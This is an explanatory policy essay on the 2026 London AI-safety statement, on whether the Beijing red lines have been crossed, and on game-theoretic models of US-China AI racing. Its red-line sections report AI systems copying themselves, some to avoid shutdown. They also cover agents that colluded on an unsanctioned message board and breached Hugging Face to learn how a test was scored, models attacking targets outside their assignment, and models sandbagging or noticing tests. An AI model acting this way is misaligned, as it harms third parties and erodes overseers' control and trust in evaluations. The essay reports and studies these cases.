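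The signatories put cyberattacks first. In both language versions of the statement, which Tsinghua University has published, they predicted that non-state actors with very little capacity would gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities" within a year, by April 2027. They thought some damage was already likely because governments had been slow to prepare. As evidence, they said that the most advanced systems, which they did not name, could complete in hours coding work that takes expert teams weeks, and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

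This is the most precise forecast in the statements, but it will be difficult to check because governments keep their best cyberattack capabilities secret and the signatories did not specify which of these private attackers would gain. An attack that shut down a hospital would fit their description, but criminals have been able to do that for years without AI. An attack on a national electricity grid by a few people with little training would be much better evidence for the forecast.

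The signatories expected biological misuse to follow "on a slower timeline". They said that the most advanced systems had gone in two years from scoring well below experts with PhDs to outperforming them at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. But by mid-2025 such systems could help non-experts with only some steps of laboratory work. This gap is a good reason to put biology second, since a person with an excellent protocol may still fail to carry it out in the lab.

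The culprits in the London text are private individuals and groups, but the English and Chinese versions define them differently. The English footnote covers any non-governmental entity with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. The Chinese footnote defines non-state actors as those "acting without government authorisation" (未经政府授权). A private company that a government hires to break into foreign computers could therefore fall under the English definition, but the Chinese one excludes it because it has authorisation.

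On either definition, the signatories objected to the spread of abilities that "were previously concentrated in states" and said nothing against a government's own use of AI for cyberattacks. This resembles nuclear non-proliferation, but the nuclear treaty also commits the states that already have the weapons to pursue disarmament. The London signatories did not ask the United States and China for any similar restraint.

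The later statements named both countries, which the scientists in Beijing and Venice had not done. They gave leading AI jurisdictions, "the US and China in particular", a special responsibility for coordination. Because the statements blamed private actors, either government could accept that responsibility without admitting fault.

The London signatories asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds of cyber ability instead of red lines. A model that reached a threshold would be tested before deployment, and its release would be delayed where necessary. The signatories also wanted developers to give verified defenders early access, so that they could repair the flaws the model finds, and to check the identity of anyone who wants its most dangerous functions. These measures are meant to control who can use such systems, whereas the Beijing signatories wanted nobody to build systems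 that could autonomously carry out seriously damaging attacks.

The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since a model that finds flaws for a human expert does not cross the Beijing red line. But the approach changed considerably. By April 2026, systems with impressive offensive skills existed and defenders had a legitimate use for them, so a ban would have come late and deprived defenders of useful tools.

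The signatories wanted a "legal compact" to establish the thresholds, "rather than voluntary commitments alone", but did not say who would be party to it. Governments and developers would set the thresholds jointly, so the most natural reading is an agreement between each government and its own companies. The Chinese phrase, 法律契约, is close to "legal contract" and fits that reading, but the signatories may have meant a treaty between states. If they meant agreements with companies, the United States and China could act without negotiating with each other, and the demand is far less ambitious than the Beijing plan for international audits.

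The London statement also omits demands for a new international body, limits on market access, a fixed share of research budgets and ways to verify other states' claims. Instead, the signatories said that each leading country should build its own capacity to evaluate models. Countries would cooperate mainly by sharing information about threats, with help from bodies such as Interpol.

In return, the domestic measures are more concrete than before. In biology the signatories wanted:

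- compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material, so that suppliers do not unknowingly make part of a dangerous pathogen;
- access to the riskiest biological data and AI capabilities only for vetted users, until broader defences mature;
- tiered oversight like the biosafety levels of laboratories, with authorities testing the riskiest models early, so that developers do not make the important judgements alone;
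- the removal of the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of open-weight models, which access controls cannot protect.

China would probably have to do more than the United States to meet the last request, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, but Chinese scientists still signed the statement. The signatories admitted that data filtering is not a lasting solution and hoped only that it would slow the spread while researchers developed something better.

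Loss of control appears once in the statement, in the closing paragraph. The signatories wrote that events in cybersecurity should serve as a warning about biology and about the "broader set of risks ahead", including loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems.

The English and Chinese versions also differ on how much is at stake, although the Chinese is labelled as the official translation. The English refers to "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the Chinese refers to hundreds of billions of dollars (数千亿美元) and tens of millions of lives (数千万条生命). The group cannot have agreed to both, and the most likely explanation is a mistranslation. The mistake is small, but it suggests that few people compared the two texts closely before publication, so readers should be cautious about drawing conclusions from a single word in either, including in the definition of a non-state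 actor.

### Why did the subject change?

The participants wrote that the potential for harm was "currently most acute in the cyber domain" and pointed to what the newest models could do. This explains why they put cyberattacks before biology. It explains less well why they moved loss of control to the last paragraph, since they did not compare its urgency with that of cyberattacks. No participant seems to have publicly explained the decision, so any further explanation is inference.

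The simplest inference is that the organisers chose a different subject, as they had for every meeting. According to Tsinghua University, the scientists came to London to discuss how to prevent AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society. If that was the agenda, their statement about attacks is weak evidence of how they would have ranked the dangers in an open discussion.

The statements also have more in common than the table suggests. The 2023 statement, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI published, also treated misuse as the nearer risk and escape from human control as the later one. In London the scientists followed the same order and wrote that they had "warned of exactly this dynamic". The Shanghai statement, which concentrated on deception, therefore looks like the exception. But its signatories also said that some systems were already undermining their makers'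 control, and nothing in the London text suggests that this problem had gone away.

Another possibility is that the organisers wanted a subject on which governments would act. The requests fit this idea fairly well, because countries already have cybersecurity agencies, police forces and some rules on DNA synthesis, so officials could start work without creating new kinds of institution. The one-year deadline gives them a reason to hurry, and no government wants terrorists to be able to cut off its electricity. By contrast, nobody yet knows how to write the safety case that the Venice signatories wanted for advanced systems. This explanation is plausible, but the only evidence for it is the text, and a legal compact would be an odd request if ease had been the only aim.

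Events in Shanghai three months later show that there was interest in the theme in China. On 18 July 2026 the China AI Safety and Development Association, a government-backed coalition of research institutions, held a private discussion on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. Yao's institute co-hosted it, according to Tsinghua AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). WAIC's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) describes advances in frontier AI as a potential threat to critical infrastructure. These events don't show that the scientists chose the theme to suit officials, or that officials took it from the scientists, since both could have been reacting to the same new models. The same paragraph of the chair's statement also calls for measures against malicious use and for AI to remain under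 human control, so at least in that setting the organisers would not have had to leave out one of these dangers to get attention for the other.

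## Have the red lines been crossed, and could anyone tell?

On a literal reading of the Beijing statement, AI systems have probably crossed at least two of its five red lines. The lines on autonomous replication and cyberattacks prohibit abilities, and researchers have seen systems with abilities very close to those. The other three lines are harder to judge, partly because they use words such as "substantially" and "consistently" without numerical thresholds. The signatories wanted scientists to develop tests before there was any meaningful risk of AI crossing the lines, but in several cases the abilities seem to have appeared before the tests.

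### What a test of a red line needs

To test whether a system has crossed a red line, someone must first decide which ability or behaviour counts, how much of it is too much, how to measure it, and who may declare the line crossed. The Beijing text's line on weapons specifies little beyond the ability. In a full test, the ability might be guiding a novice through making a nerve agent, and the threshold might be that twice as many novices succeed with the model as with a search engine. Experimenters could measure this by giving harmless stand-in tasks to two groups. Someone would then need the authority to stop the model's release based on the result.

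AI companies have filled these gaps themselves. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), their safety policies usually contain red lines, and a developer whose model reaches one must pause until it knows how to make the model safe. The company therefore chooses the threshold, runs the test and judges the result.

Some thresholds are also odd. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, described one developer whose limit for loss of control was a dishonesty rate of one in two on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure, so a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. The same developer's limit for biology and chemistry was to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, which measures how often a model refuses more than what it knows. Still, an outsider could at least check these limits, whereas the Institute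 found no public safety framework for three other developers.

### Replication

In December 2024 four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had already crossed this line, in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024). They tested two models that anyone can download, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. They connected each model to a program that let it run commands on a computer, told it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device", and did not intervene. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Neither model refused in any trial. Meta's model succeeded in five of its ten trials and Alibaba's in nine of ten.

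In a larger follow-up study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), the group gave 32 AI systems ten attempts each and reported that 11 could copy themselves. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters, which can run on a personal computer, to 70% for one with 123 billion. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their own, stronger models could complete only a few of the tasks involved in self-replication. The Fudan group complained that the companies had not published enough detail about the software around their models for others to repeat the tests.

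The Beijing line concerns what a system is able to do, and a system that can copy itself when told to could presumably do so without being told. The objection that a human had approved the copying in these studies, because the experimenters ordered it, is therefore not very convincing. The group also reported a few cases in which a system working on another task learned that people meant to shut it down and copied itself without being instructed to.

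A better objection is that the systems had a lot of help. The researchers gave each system access to its model's files and to a target machine with enough computing power. A system escaping from a real company would have to find and pay for computers without anyone noticing. It would also need its own parameters, which companies such as OpenAI keep on their servers. The Fudan group mainly used downloadable models for this reason.

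The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers more of those steps. The Institute's component tasks include passing a financial company's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on computers and keeping access to them. The Institute stressed that the tasks are simplified, and it thought models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. It had seen no model try to copy itself spontaneously.

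In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that might lead to a loss of control. Three of them scored each study on whether it measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole ability, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They called the evidence on replication "speculative" because a Fudan study conflicted with an early round of the British tests. All three scorers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks from AI, so they had no obvious motive to play the evidence down. But the review covered only models released up to mid-2025, and the British scores were still rising that summer.

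By May 2026 the objection about help had weakened. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported tests in which a model had to break into a vulnerable server without help and install a working copy of itself, which then did the same to the next server. Within about a year, the success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81%, and that of OpenAI's models rose from 0% to 33%. One downloadable Alibaba model spread across four machines on three continents after a single instruction.

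Some systems can copy themselves under controlled conditions, and the Beijing red line contains no exception for easy conditions. The signatories presumably feared a system that could keep its copies running while a competent company or government tried to delete them, and nobody has shown that a system can do this.

### Improvement

Developers still seem not to have crossed the self-improvement red line, because people approve the work and help with it, but they are doing less and less of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the company's model Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The share of AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings, so they are rough at best.

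OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that a person had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. This figure is more relevant to the Beijing line than any figure for lines of code because it measures human assistance.

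Human approval keeps the companies' practice within the wording of the red line. But the line forbids the ability itself, so a model that could have done the whole job alone would cross it even if humans had approved the work. The little independent evidence available suggests that models can't yet do the whole job alone. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents unpublished research questions from two projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

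Two case studies aren't enough to establish whether this line has been crossed, and the most capable systems are inside the companies that develop them. Outsiders would probably learn that a model had crossed it only if its developer told them.

### Weapons

Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The tests did not establish that the models could provide such help, but the Beijing signatories put the burden of proof on developers. By that standard, a model fails if its developer cannot rule out the danger, and the case for releasing it depends on how good the safeguards are. The UK AI Security Institute has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has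 tested, though the best safeguards have become much harder to defeat.

The Institute has also supplied the baseline that the Beijing text lacks. It asked people without scientific training to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those with access to a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (the reported range was 2.8 to 7.9, probably a 95% confidence interval). That looks like a substantial increase. But recovering a virus is a standard technique, and a feasible protocol is still far from a weapon.

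Developers' own thresholds are higher than the Beijing line. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that without its safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but decided that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. "Significantly uplift" means almost the same as the Beijing line's "substantially increase", so Anthropic's statement implies that the model without safeguards would cross the Beijing line but not Anthropic's threshold.

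### Cyberattacks and power seeking

The clearest case of a possible crossing is the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability, and nobody had authorised them to attack a real company.

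METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

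The Beijing line covers systems that can "autonomously" carry out attacks "resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". There is little doubt that OpenAI's agents acted autonomously, but it is harder to tell whether they caused harm that serious. No estimate of Hugging Face's losses seems to be public. The attack evidently didn't ruin the company, since Nvidia confirmed seven weeks later that it was buying it for $12.93 billion, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn...* (September 2026). If the line applied only to damage that had already happened, OpenAI could reasonably argue that its agents had not crossed it.

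But the line applies to what systems can do. Agents that can break into a large technology company could probably break into one where an intrusion would cost more, such as a payment processor, unless Hugging Face was unusually easy to attack. That is possible, but many companies have worse security. On balance, the July attack is good evidence that some systems have the forbidden ability.

Other evidence points the same way. The UK AI Security Institute found that models could complete half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2025, up from about a tenth in early 2024, and that a model completed an expert-level task for the first time that year. In May 2026 the institute added that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete alone was doubling faster than before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) classified GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" cyber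 level, the highest in its safety framework. OpenAI started releasing the model two days later and reserved its full cyber abilities for a small group of testers, whereas the Beijing signatories wanted no such system to exist.

The July attack is also relevant to the line on power seeking. The agents gained access to another company's computers without permission, which is an undue increase in power on almost any reading. They were probably only trying to do well on a test and would have had no use for the access afterwards. But the signatories made no exception for power that a system seeks as a means to something else, which is the kind they had most reason to worry about.

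Before July, the evidence on this red line came mainly from staged scenarios. Uuk and colleagues describe a study in which 16 major models were threatened with shutdown, and some acted harmfully to prevent it. They rated this only weak evidence of self-preservation, because the experimenters had made harmful action the only way for a model to pursue its goal. The July attack differs from such studies in that nobody designed it to produce a striking result.

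It doesn't seem to have been a one-off either. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). In September the British institute published results from a simulation in which it had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards. An early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs without being asked to, compared with 6.3% for an older OpenAI model (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, September 2026). Those figures may not carry over to the released product, but the increase is worrying.

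### Deception

Deception is especially hard to test for. Testers can see when a model fails to copy itself, but a model that successfully hides an ability looks weak, so they have no reason to look further. As a result, a model that had crossed this red line would often produce the same test results as a safe one.

Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. The UK AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for signs of deliberate underperformance. It found no model reasoning openly about underperforming, although in a few cases models noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently. Models can underperform on purpose when told to, and the Institute's methods of catching them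 became less accurate on a more complex task. The lack of open reasoning about underperformance is therefore mildly reassuring about the models of 2025, but would be weaker evidence about stronger ones.

Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for strategic deception "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability that models deceive. Six of the seven assessments found signs of deception and one pointed against it, but most of the experiments prompted or strongly guided the models towards deception. The reviewers also warn that a fully realistic experiment on the most dangerous abilities might be too dangerous to run, so there is probably a limit to how good the evidence can become.

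The most recent case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. It shelved the release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was permitted to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The model's behaviour is bad news, but it is fairly good news about the deception line that the designers noticed the problem, since this means the model had not consistently misled them about it.

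The July attack is less reassuring, since OpenAI took a week after it ended to conclude that its agents were responsible, and the victim had gone public by then. The Beijing line requires that a system "cause" its designers to misunderstand how likely it is to cross another line, whether or not it does so on purpose, and OpenAI clearly did misunderstand for a while. It is unclear whether one such episode counts as "consistent".

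### Thresholds in China

The most developed Chinese attempt to set thresholds comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the hosts of the 2025 IDAIS meeting. The laboratory uses red lines for intolerable outcomes and yellow lines as early warnings. The basic idea appears in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which the laboratory takes as a guide. It is close to the early-warning thresholds that the IDAIS signatories proposed in Venice three months before the paper.

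Shanghai AI Lab wrote its framework with Concordia AI. To draw a line, the assessors ask where a model will run, who or what might cause harm with it, and which abilities would make that harm possible. They then place the model in a green zone (routine release with monitoring), a yellow zone (stronger safeguards and controlled release) or a red zone (suspending development or release). In July 2025, the lab published results for 18 Chinese, American and French models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*.

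| Risk area | Result, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All models green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All models green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biology and chemistry | Yellow not ruled out for most |
| Collusion between agents | No zone given |

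No model was in the red zone. The AI research test measured whether models pretended to share their developers' aims while pursuing others, so its green result doesn't show whether they could improve an AI system, which is what the Beijing line is about.

The laboratory has continued to update its tests. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) added a harder replication test, in which the model faces repeated threats of termination, and covered newer systems, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They also found that mixing as little as 1–5% of flawed examples into a model's training data could make it dishonest in unrelated areas. Zeng Yi, who signed the Beijing statement, helped develop a second Chinese set of tests, presented in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

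At least one Chinese company has started to apply the Shanghai lines. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published jointly by Concordia AI and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI), adopts them. Two of Z.AI's leaders have signed IDAIS statements. Tse, Galeev and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, since nobody can withdraw it or monitor its use. They cite Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example. Vetted security partners examined it first, then the company broadened access, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

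The paper leaves loss of control out of its list of risks that open release makes worse, citing a lack of substantial evidence. This is questionable, because a model can copy itself completely only if it can access its own parameters, and open release makes that easy. The Fudan experiments mainly used open-weight models for this reason.

The Chinese government has its own Framework 2.0, which is easy to confuse with the second version of the Shanghai one. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the government's framework warns about terrorists obtaining weapons knowledge through AI and about the loss of human control.

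### Could the two countries agree that a line had been crossed?

In 2025, two Shanghai institutions reached opposite conclusions about whether AI had crossed the red line on replication. The Fudan group announced that it had, while the Shanghai AI Laboratory found no model past the line. They disagreed mainly about what a red line is. Fudan, like the Beijing text, treated the ability to make a copy as enough. The laboratory asked whether that ability, in its setting, amounted to an intolerable outcome, and gave a few models a yellow warning. If Chinese scientists can disagree this much with each other, a dispute between Washington and Beijing would not necessarily mean that either side was acting in bad faith.

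Measurement may be the easiest part to agree on. The Shanghai laboratory tested American models alongside Chinese ones and ran some of its tests on software that the British institute had written and given away, so an American laboratory could repeat them. Agreeing on the threshold would be harder, partly because Tse and colleagues say in the new framework for open-weight models that the same ability can be above or below the threshold depending on how well a society could withstand the harm. This is sensible, since a country with well-protected hospitals has less to fear from a hacking tool. But it also means that the United States and China could both be right while drawing opposite conclusions from the same test results for the same model.

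Limited access to models is another obstacle. Anyone can download and examine the leading Chinese open-weight models, whereas Chinese scientists can use the strongest American models only through the companies' services, if at all. The systems most likely to cross a line are unreleased ones, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, and neither country will readily show these to the other.

Nobody has the authority to settle such a dispute. In Venice, the signatories of the IDAIS statement wanted developers to prove their case to "domestic authorities", so each government would judge its own companies. The *International AI Safety Report* is probably the nearest thing to a common scientific referee, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin are among its senior advisers. However, China is on its list of countries that nominated experts and the United States is not, and the report makes no policy recommendations. Even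 people who want red lines disagree on what they should cover. Participants at a meeting in Athens identified seven areas, including autonomous weapons and human rights, without full consensus on the specific lines, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026).

It would be easier to agree that an incident had happened than that a model had a forbidden ability. The July attack had a date, a victim, a developer that admitted responsibility and an outside investigator. Chinese officials could accept these facts without sharing any American view of thresholds, and the incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 is meant for warnings about serious AI incidents. But the victim was American. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether it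 was an accident or an attack by the United States. They would have waited a week to learn whose agents were responsible, and then had only the word of an American company and an American investigator that nobody had ordered the break-in.

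## Why might rivals agree more easily on loss of control?

Two rival governments can discuss an AI accident more easily than an attack because neither has to accuse the other of anything. An uncontrolled system would also harm both the country that built it and its rival, and banning such systems would not deprive either army of a weapon it wants.

### The argument

Weapons normally hurt someone else, but an AI system that its makers could no longer control could be as dangerous to them as to anyone else. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this point against Americans who want their government to win a race to artificial superintelligence (a system far better than people at nearly all mental tasks). Supporters of a race assume that the winner's system could overwhelm any army in the world. If they are right, losing control of its own system would put the United States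 in mortal danger. Supporters also assume that the system would improve too fast for other countries to catch up, which would leave its makers very little time to work out how to control it. The people who expect the most from winning therefore have the most reason to worry about losing control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that is.

A warning about loss of control blames neither country, which matters because people from both have to sign the same text. A Chinese scientist admits nothing about China by agreeing that software might escape its makers' control. Signing would be much harder if the text described the risk as coming from an adversary.

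In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, explain that both sides benefited from preventing an accidental war, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. They think rivals could, on similar terms, share methods of stopping AI systems from copying or improving themselves without approval. Yoshua Bengio and two members of the Safe AI Forum co-wrote the paper, so its view is probably close to that of the dialogues' organisers.

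The point about weapons is still the weakest of the three. A lock on a warhead doesn't make it less destructive, but many limits on what an AI system may do alone would make the system less useful to an army. Katzke and Futerman themselves call autonomous action a key part of superintelligence's military potential. Officers may not want a system that disobeys them, but they may well want one that can break into a network without asking for help at each step, which is close to what the Beijing red line on cyberattacks forbids.

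### A model with two countries

A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate when shared danger is enough to make rivals hold back.

Two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. Racing might mean building a system that can improve itself without human approval, and holding back might mean keeping to the Beijing red line against this. The rules are:

- A country that races alone gains V, and its rival loses V.
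- If both race, these gains and losses cancel out.
- Loss of control costs both countries L, whoever caused it. Its probability is p1 if one country races, p2 if both do, and zero if neither does.

This table gives one country's expected result for each pair of choices.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 0 | −V − p1·L |
| **Country races** | V − p1·L | −p2·L |

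Suppose the rival holds back. The country gets 0 if it also holds back and V − p1·L if it races, so it should hold back if the prize, V, is smaller than the expected loss it would create by racing, p1·L.

If the rival races, the country gets −V − p1·L by holding back and −p2·L by racing too. It should hold back only if V < (p2 − p1)·L. This condition is usually harder to meet, because the rival is already creating most of the danger and the country can only avoid adding to it.

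With V = 10 and L = 100, the result depends on the probabilities. If both countries hold back, each gets 0 in every case.

| p1 | p2 | Country races alone | Country holds back, rival races | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | +5 | −15 | −8 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 20% | 28% | −10 | −30 | −28 | Do what the rival does |
| 20% | 35% | −10 | −30 | −35 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

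At 5% and 8%, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is each side's best choice, but when both race they end up with −8 each, although both would have preferred 0. Both governments know that loss of control would still harm the owner, but they race anyway. Shared harm can therefore lead to agreement only if the governments also think it is likely or terrible enough to outweigh the prize.

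At 20% and 28% there are two equilibria, meaning outcomes that neither country would want to leave on its own. If each expects the other to hold back, both do, and if each expects a race, they race. The outcome depends on trust, but with these numbers they don't need much. A country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in six chance that its rival will. This threshold is sensitive to the numbers, and if p2 were 21%, it would rise to about 47%.

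At 20% and 35%, each country would hold back even if it were certain the other was racing. This holds only if a second racer makes the danger much worse, perhaps because two competing projects would both cut corners. An American government would also have to accept that China might win, which seems politically unlikely even if the numbers favor holding back.

If the model is roughly right, scientists can help by persuading both governments that the probabilities are closer to 20% than to 5%. Persuading only one isn't enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Chinese leaders do not see AI as an existential threat, according to The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* Chinese companies have limited access to computing power, so AI that improves itself beyond human control looks a long way off to them. Suppose Beijing puts the probabilities at 5% and 8%, and Washington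 puts them at 20% and 28%. China would race whatever the United States did, and the United States, expecting this, would race too.

### Misuse and attacks by the rival

Non-state misuse fits the same model. L becomes the damage done by terrorists or criminals who get hold of an advanced system after someone steals it or its developer publishes it. If they might strike either country, both conditions for holding back stay the same. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, RAND, 2026) adds up the risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation, which together could create conditions for cooperation.

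Harm from misuse would probably be shared less evenly than harm from a large-scale loss of control, because terrorists choose their targets. If only 40% of the harm fell on the country that raced, its expected harm in the second row of the table would be 8 instead of 20, and it would gain by racing alone. But a loss of control endangers both countries only if it is large enough to cross borders. In July 2026, the agents that attacked Hugging Face and their victim were both American, and China lost little or nothing.

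Misuse is the easier subject in another respect, because governments can reduce it by guarding their systems without giving up the race. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate the dangers of several possible futures, including one in which the American government takes over AI development and races for dominance. They rate the risk of misuse there as low, because the technology would spread less, but the risks of losing control and of war as high. These ratings are judgements by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the world to be able to halt AI development. Still, the distinction is sensible, since two rivals can agree to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists while each goes on building them, whereas an agreement to limit loss of control may require them to build less.

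An opinion piece in The Indian Express, *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, makes a similar point about hacking. Both governments would presumably value AI that finds weaknesses in software, but neither wants it to spread indiscriminately to malicious actors. The two countries have also cooperated against private criminals. Bucknall and colleagues mention their agreements to fight cryptocurrency money laundering.

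Unlike loss of control, a rival state's use of AI benefits one country at the other's expense, so the model contains V but no shared loss L. Without L, neither condition for holding back can hold, and both countries race. The only exception is harm that a conflict would do to both sides. Katzke and Futerman think a country that feared permanent defeat might attack its rival's data centres before the rival finished its system. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. The shared harm of war may be why the two presidents could agree in 2024 that people, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

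The model therefore separates shared harm from adversarial harm. Loss of control is a good example of a shared harm, but so is misuse by non-state actors. Whether the scientists' dialogues followed this pattern is a separate, empirical question.

### How published models compare

The oldest model in this literature, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), assumes that every team races to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how careful to be. Its score is its skill minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's care is also the probability that its system is safe, so a winner that chose 0.7 would have a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A disaster is equally bad for everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* then varies enmity, which is how much a team minds when another team succeeds safely.

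Suppose two teams don't know anyone's skill, including their own, and dropping all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible advantage in skill. If each team considers the other's success as bad as a disaster, the formulas give a 50% chance of disaster. If they mind each other's success half as much, the chance falls to zero. With five teams that each consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, it rises to 80%.

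Enmity plays the same role in their model as V does in the illustration. Even someone who cares only about loss of control therefore has reason to be wary of framing the two countries as adversaries, because persuading each government that the other's victory would be a catastrophe also makes both less careful.

Katzke and Futerman compare the situation to the second row of the table, which they call a trust dilemma. They give each country 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, they seem to intend 2 for the racer and 0 for the other, because otherwise their payoff table would not describe a trust dilemma. With these payoffs, a country should cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will.

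They also describe a case in which a country would race. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they hold back. They expect a Chinese system to lead to either a loss of control or Chinese dominance, and they regard both as equally bad. In that case they will race. They would hold back only if they were more than 90% sure that China would not build the system.

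The difference between one in nine and 90% comes mostly from how bad defeat is. In the illustration, the harm to a country is 10 if it loses the race and 100 if it loses control. If leaders think living under a rival's domination is as bad as extinction, loss of control becomes a much weaker basis for agreement. Scientists have more authority on how likely a system is to escape than on which outcome would be worse.

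RAND's Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a result between the first and second rows. In their model, countries are likely to speed up if the advantage of being first exceeds the risks they perceive. If the risks are larger, countries may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. The risks they list include uncontrolled AI, misuse by non-experts and conflict between great powers. Despite their title, they disagree with Katzke and Futerman largely about how big the risks and the advantage of being first are.

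Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for different levels of ability and calculate how bad a loss of control must be before countries pause. They measure its cost as a multiple of the value of winning safely. For two evenly matched countries, a winner-takes-all race and a 15% chance of disaster, their formulas give roughly these results:

- Below 1.6, both countries race.
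- Between 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to do what the other does.
- Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

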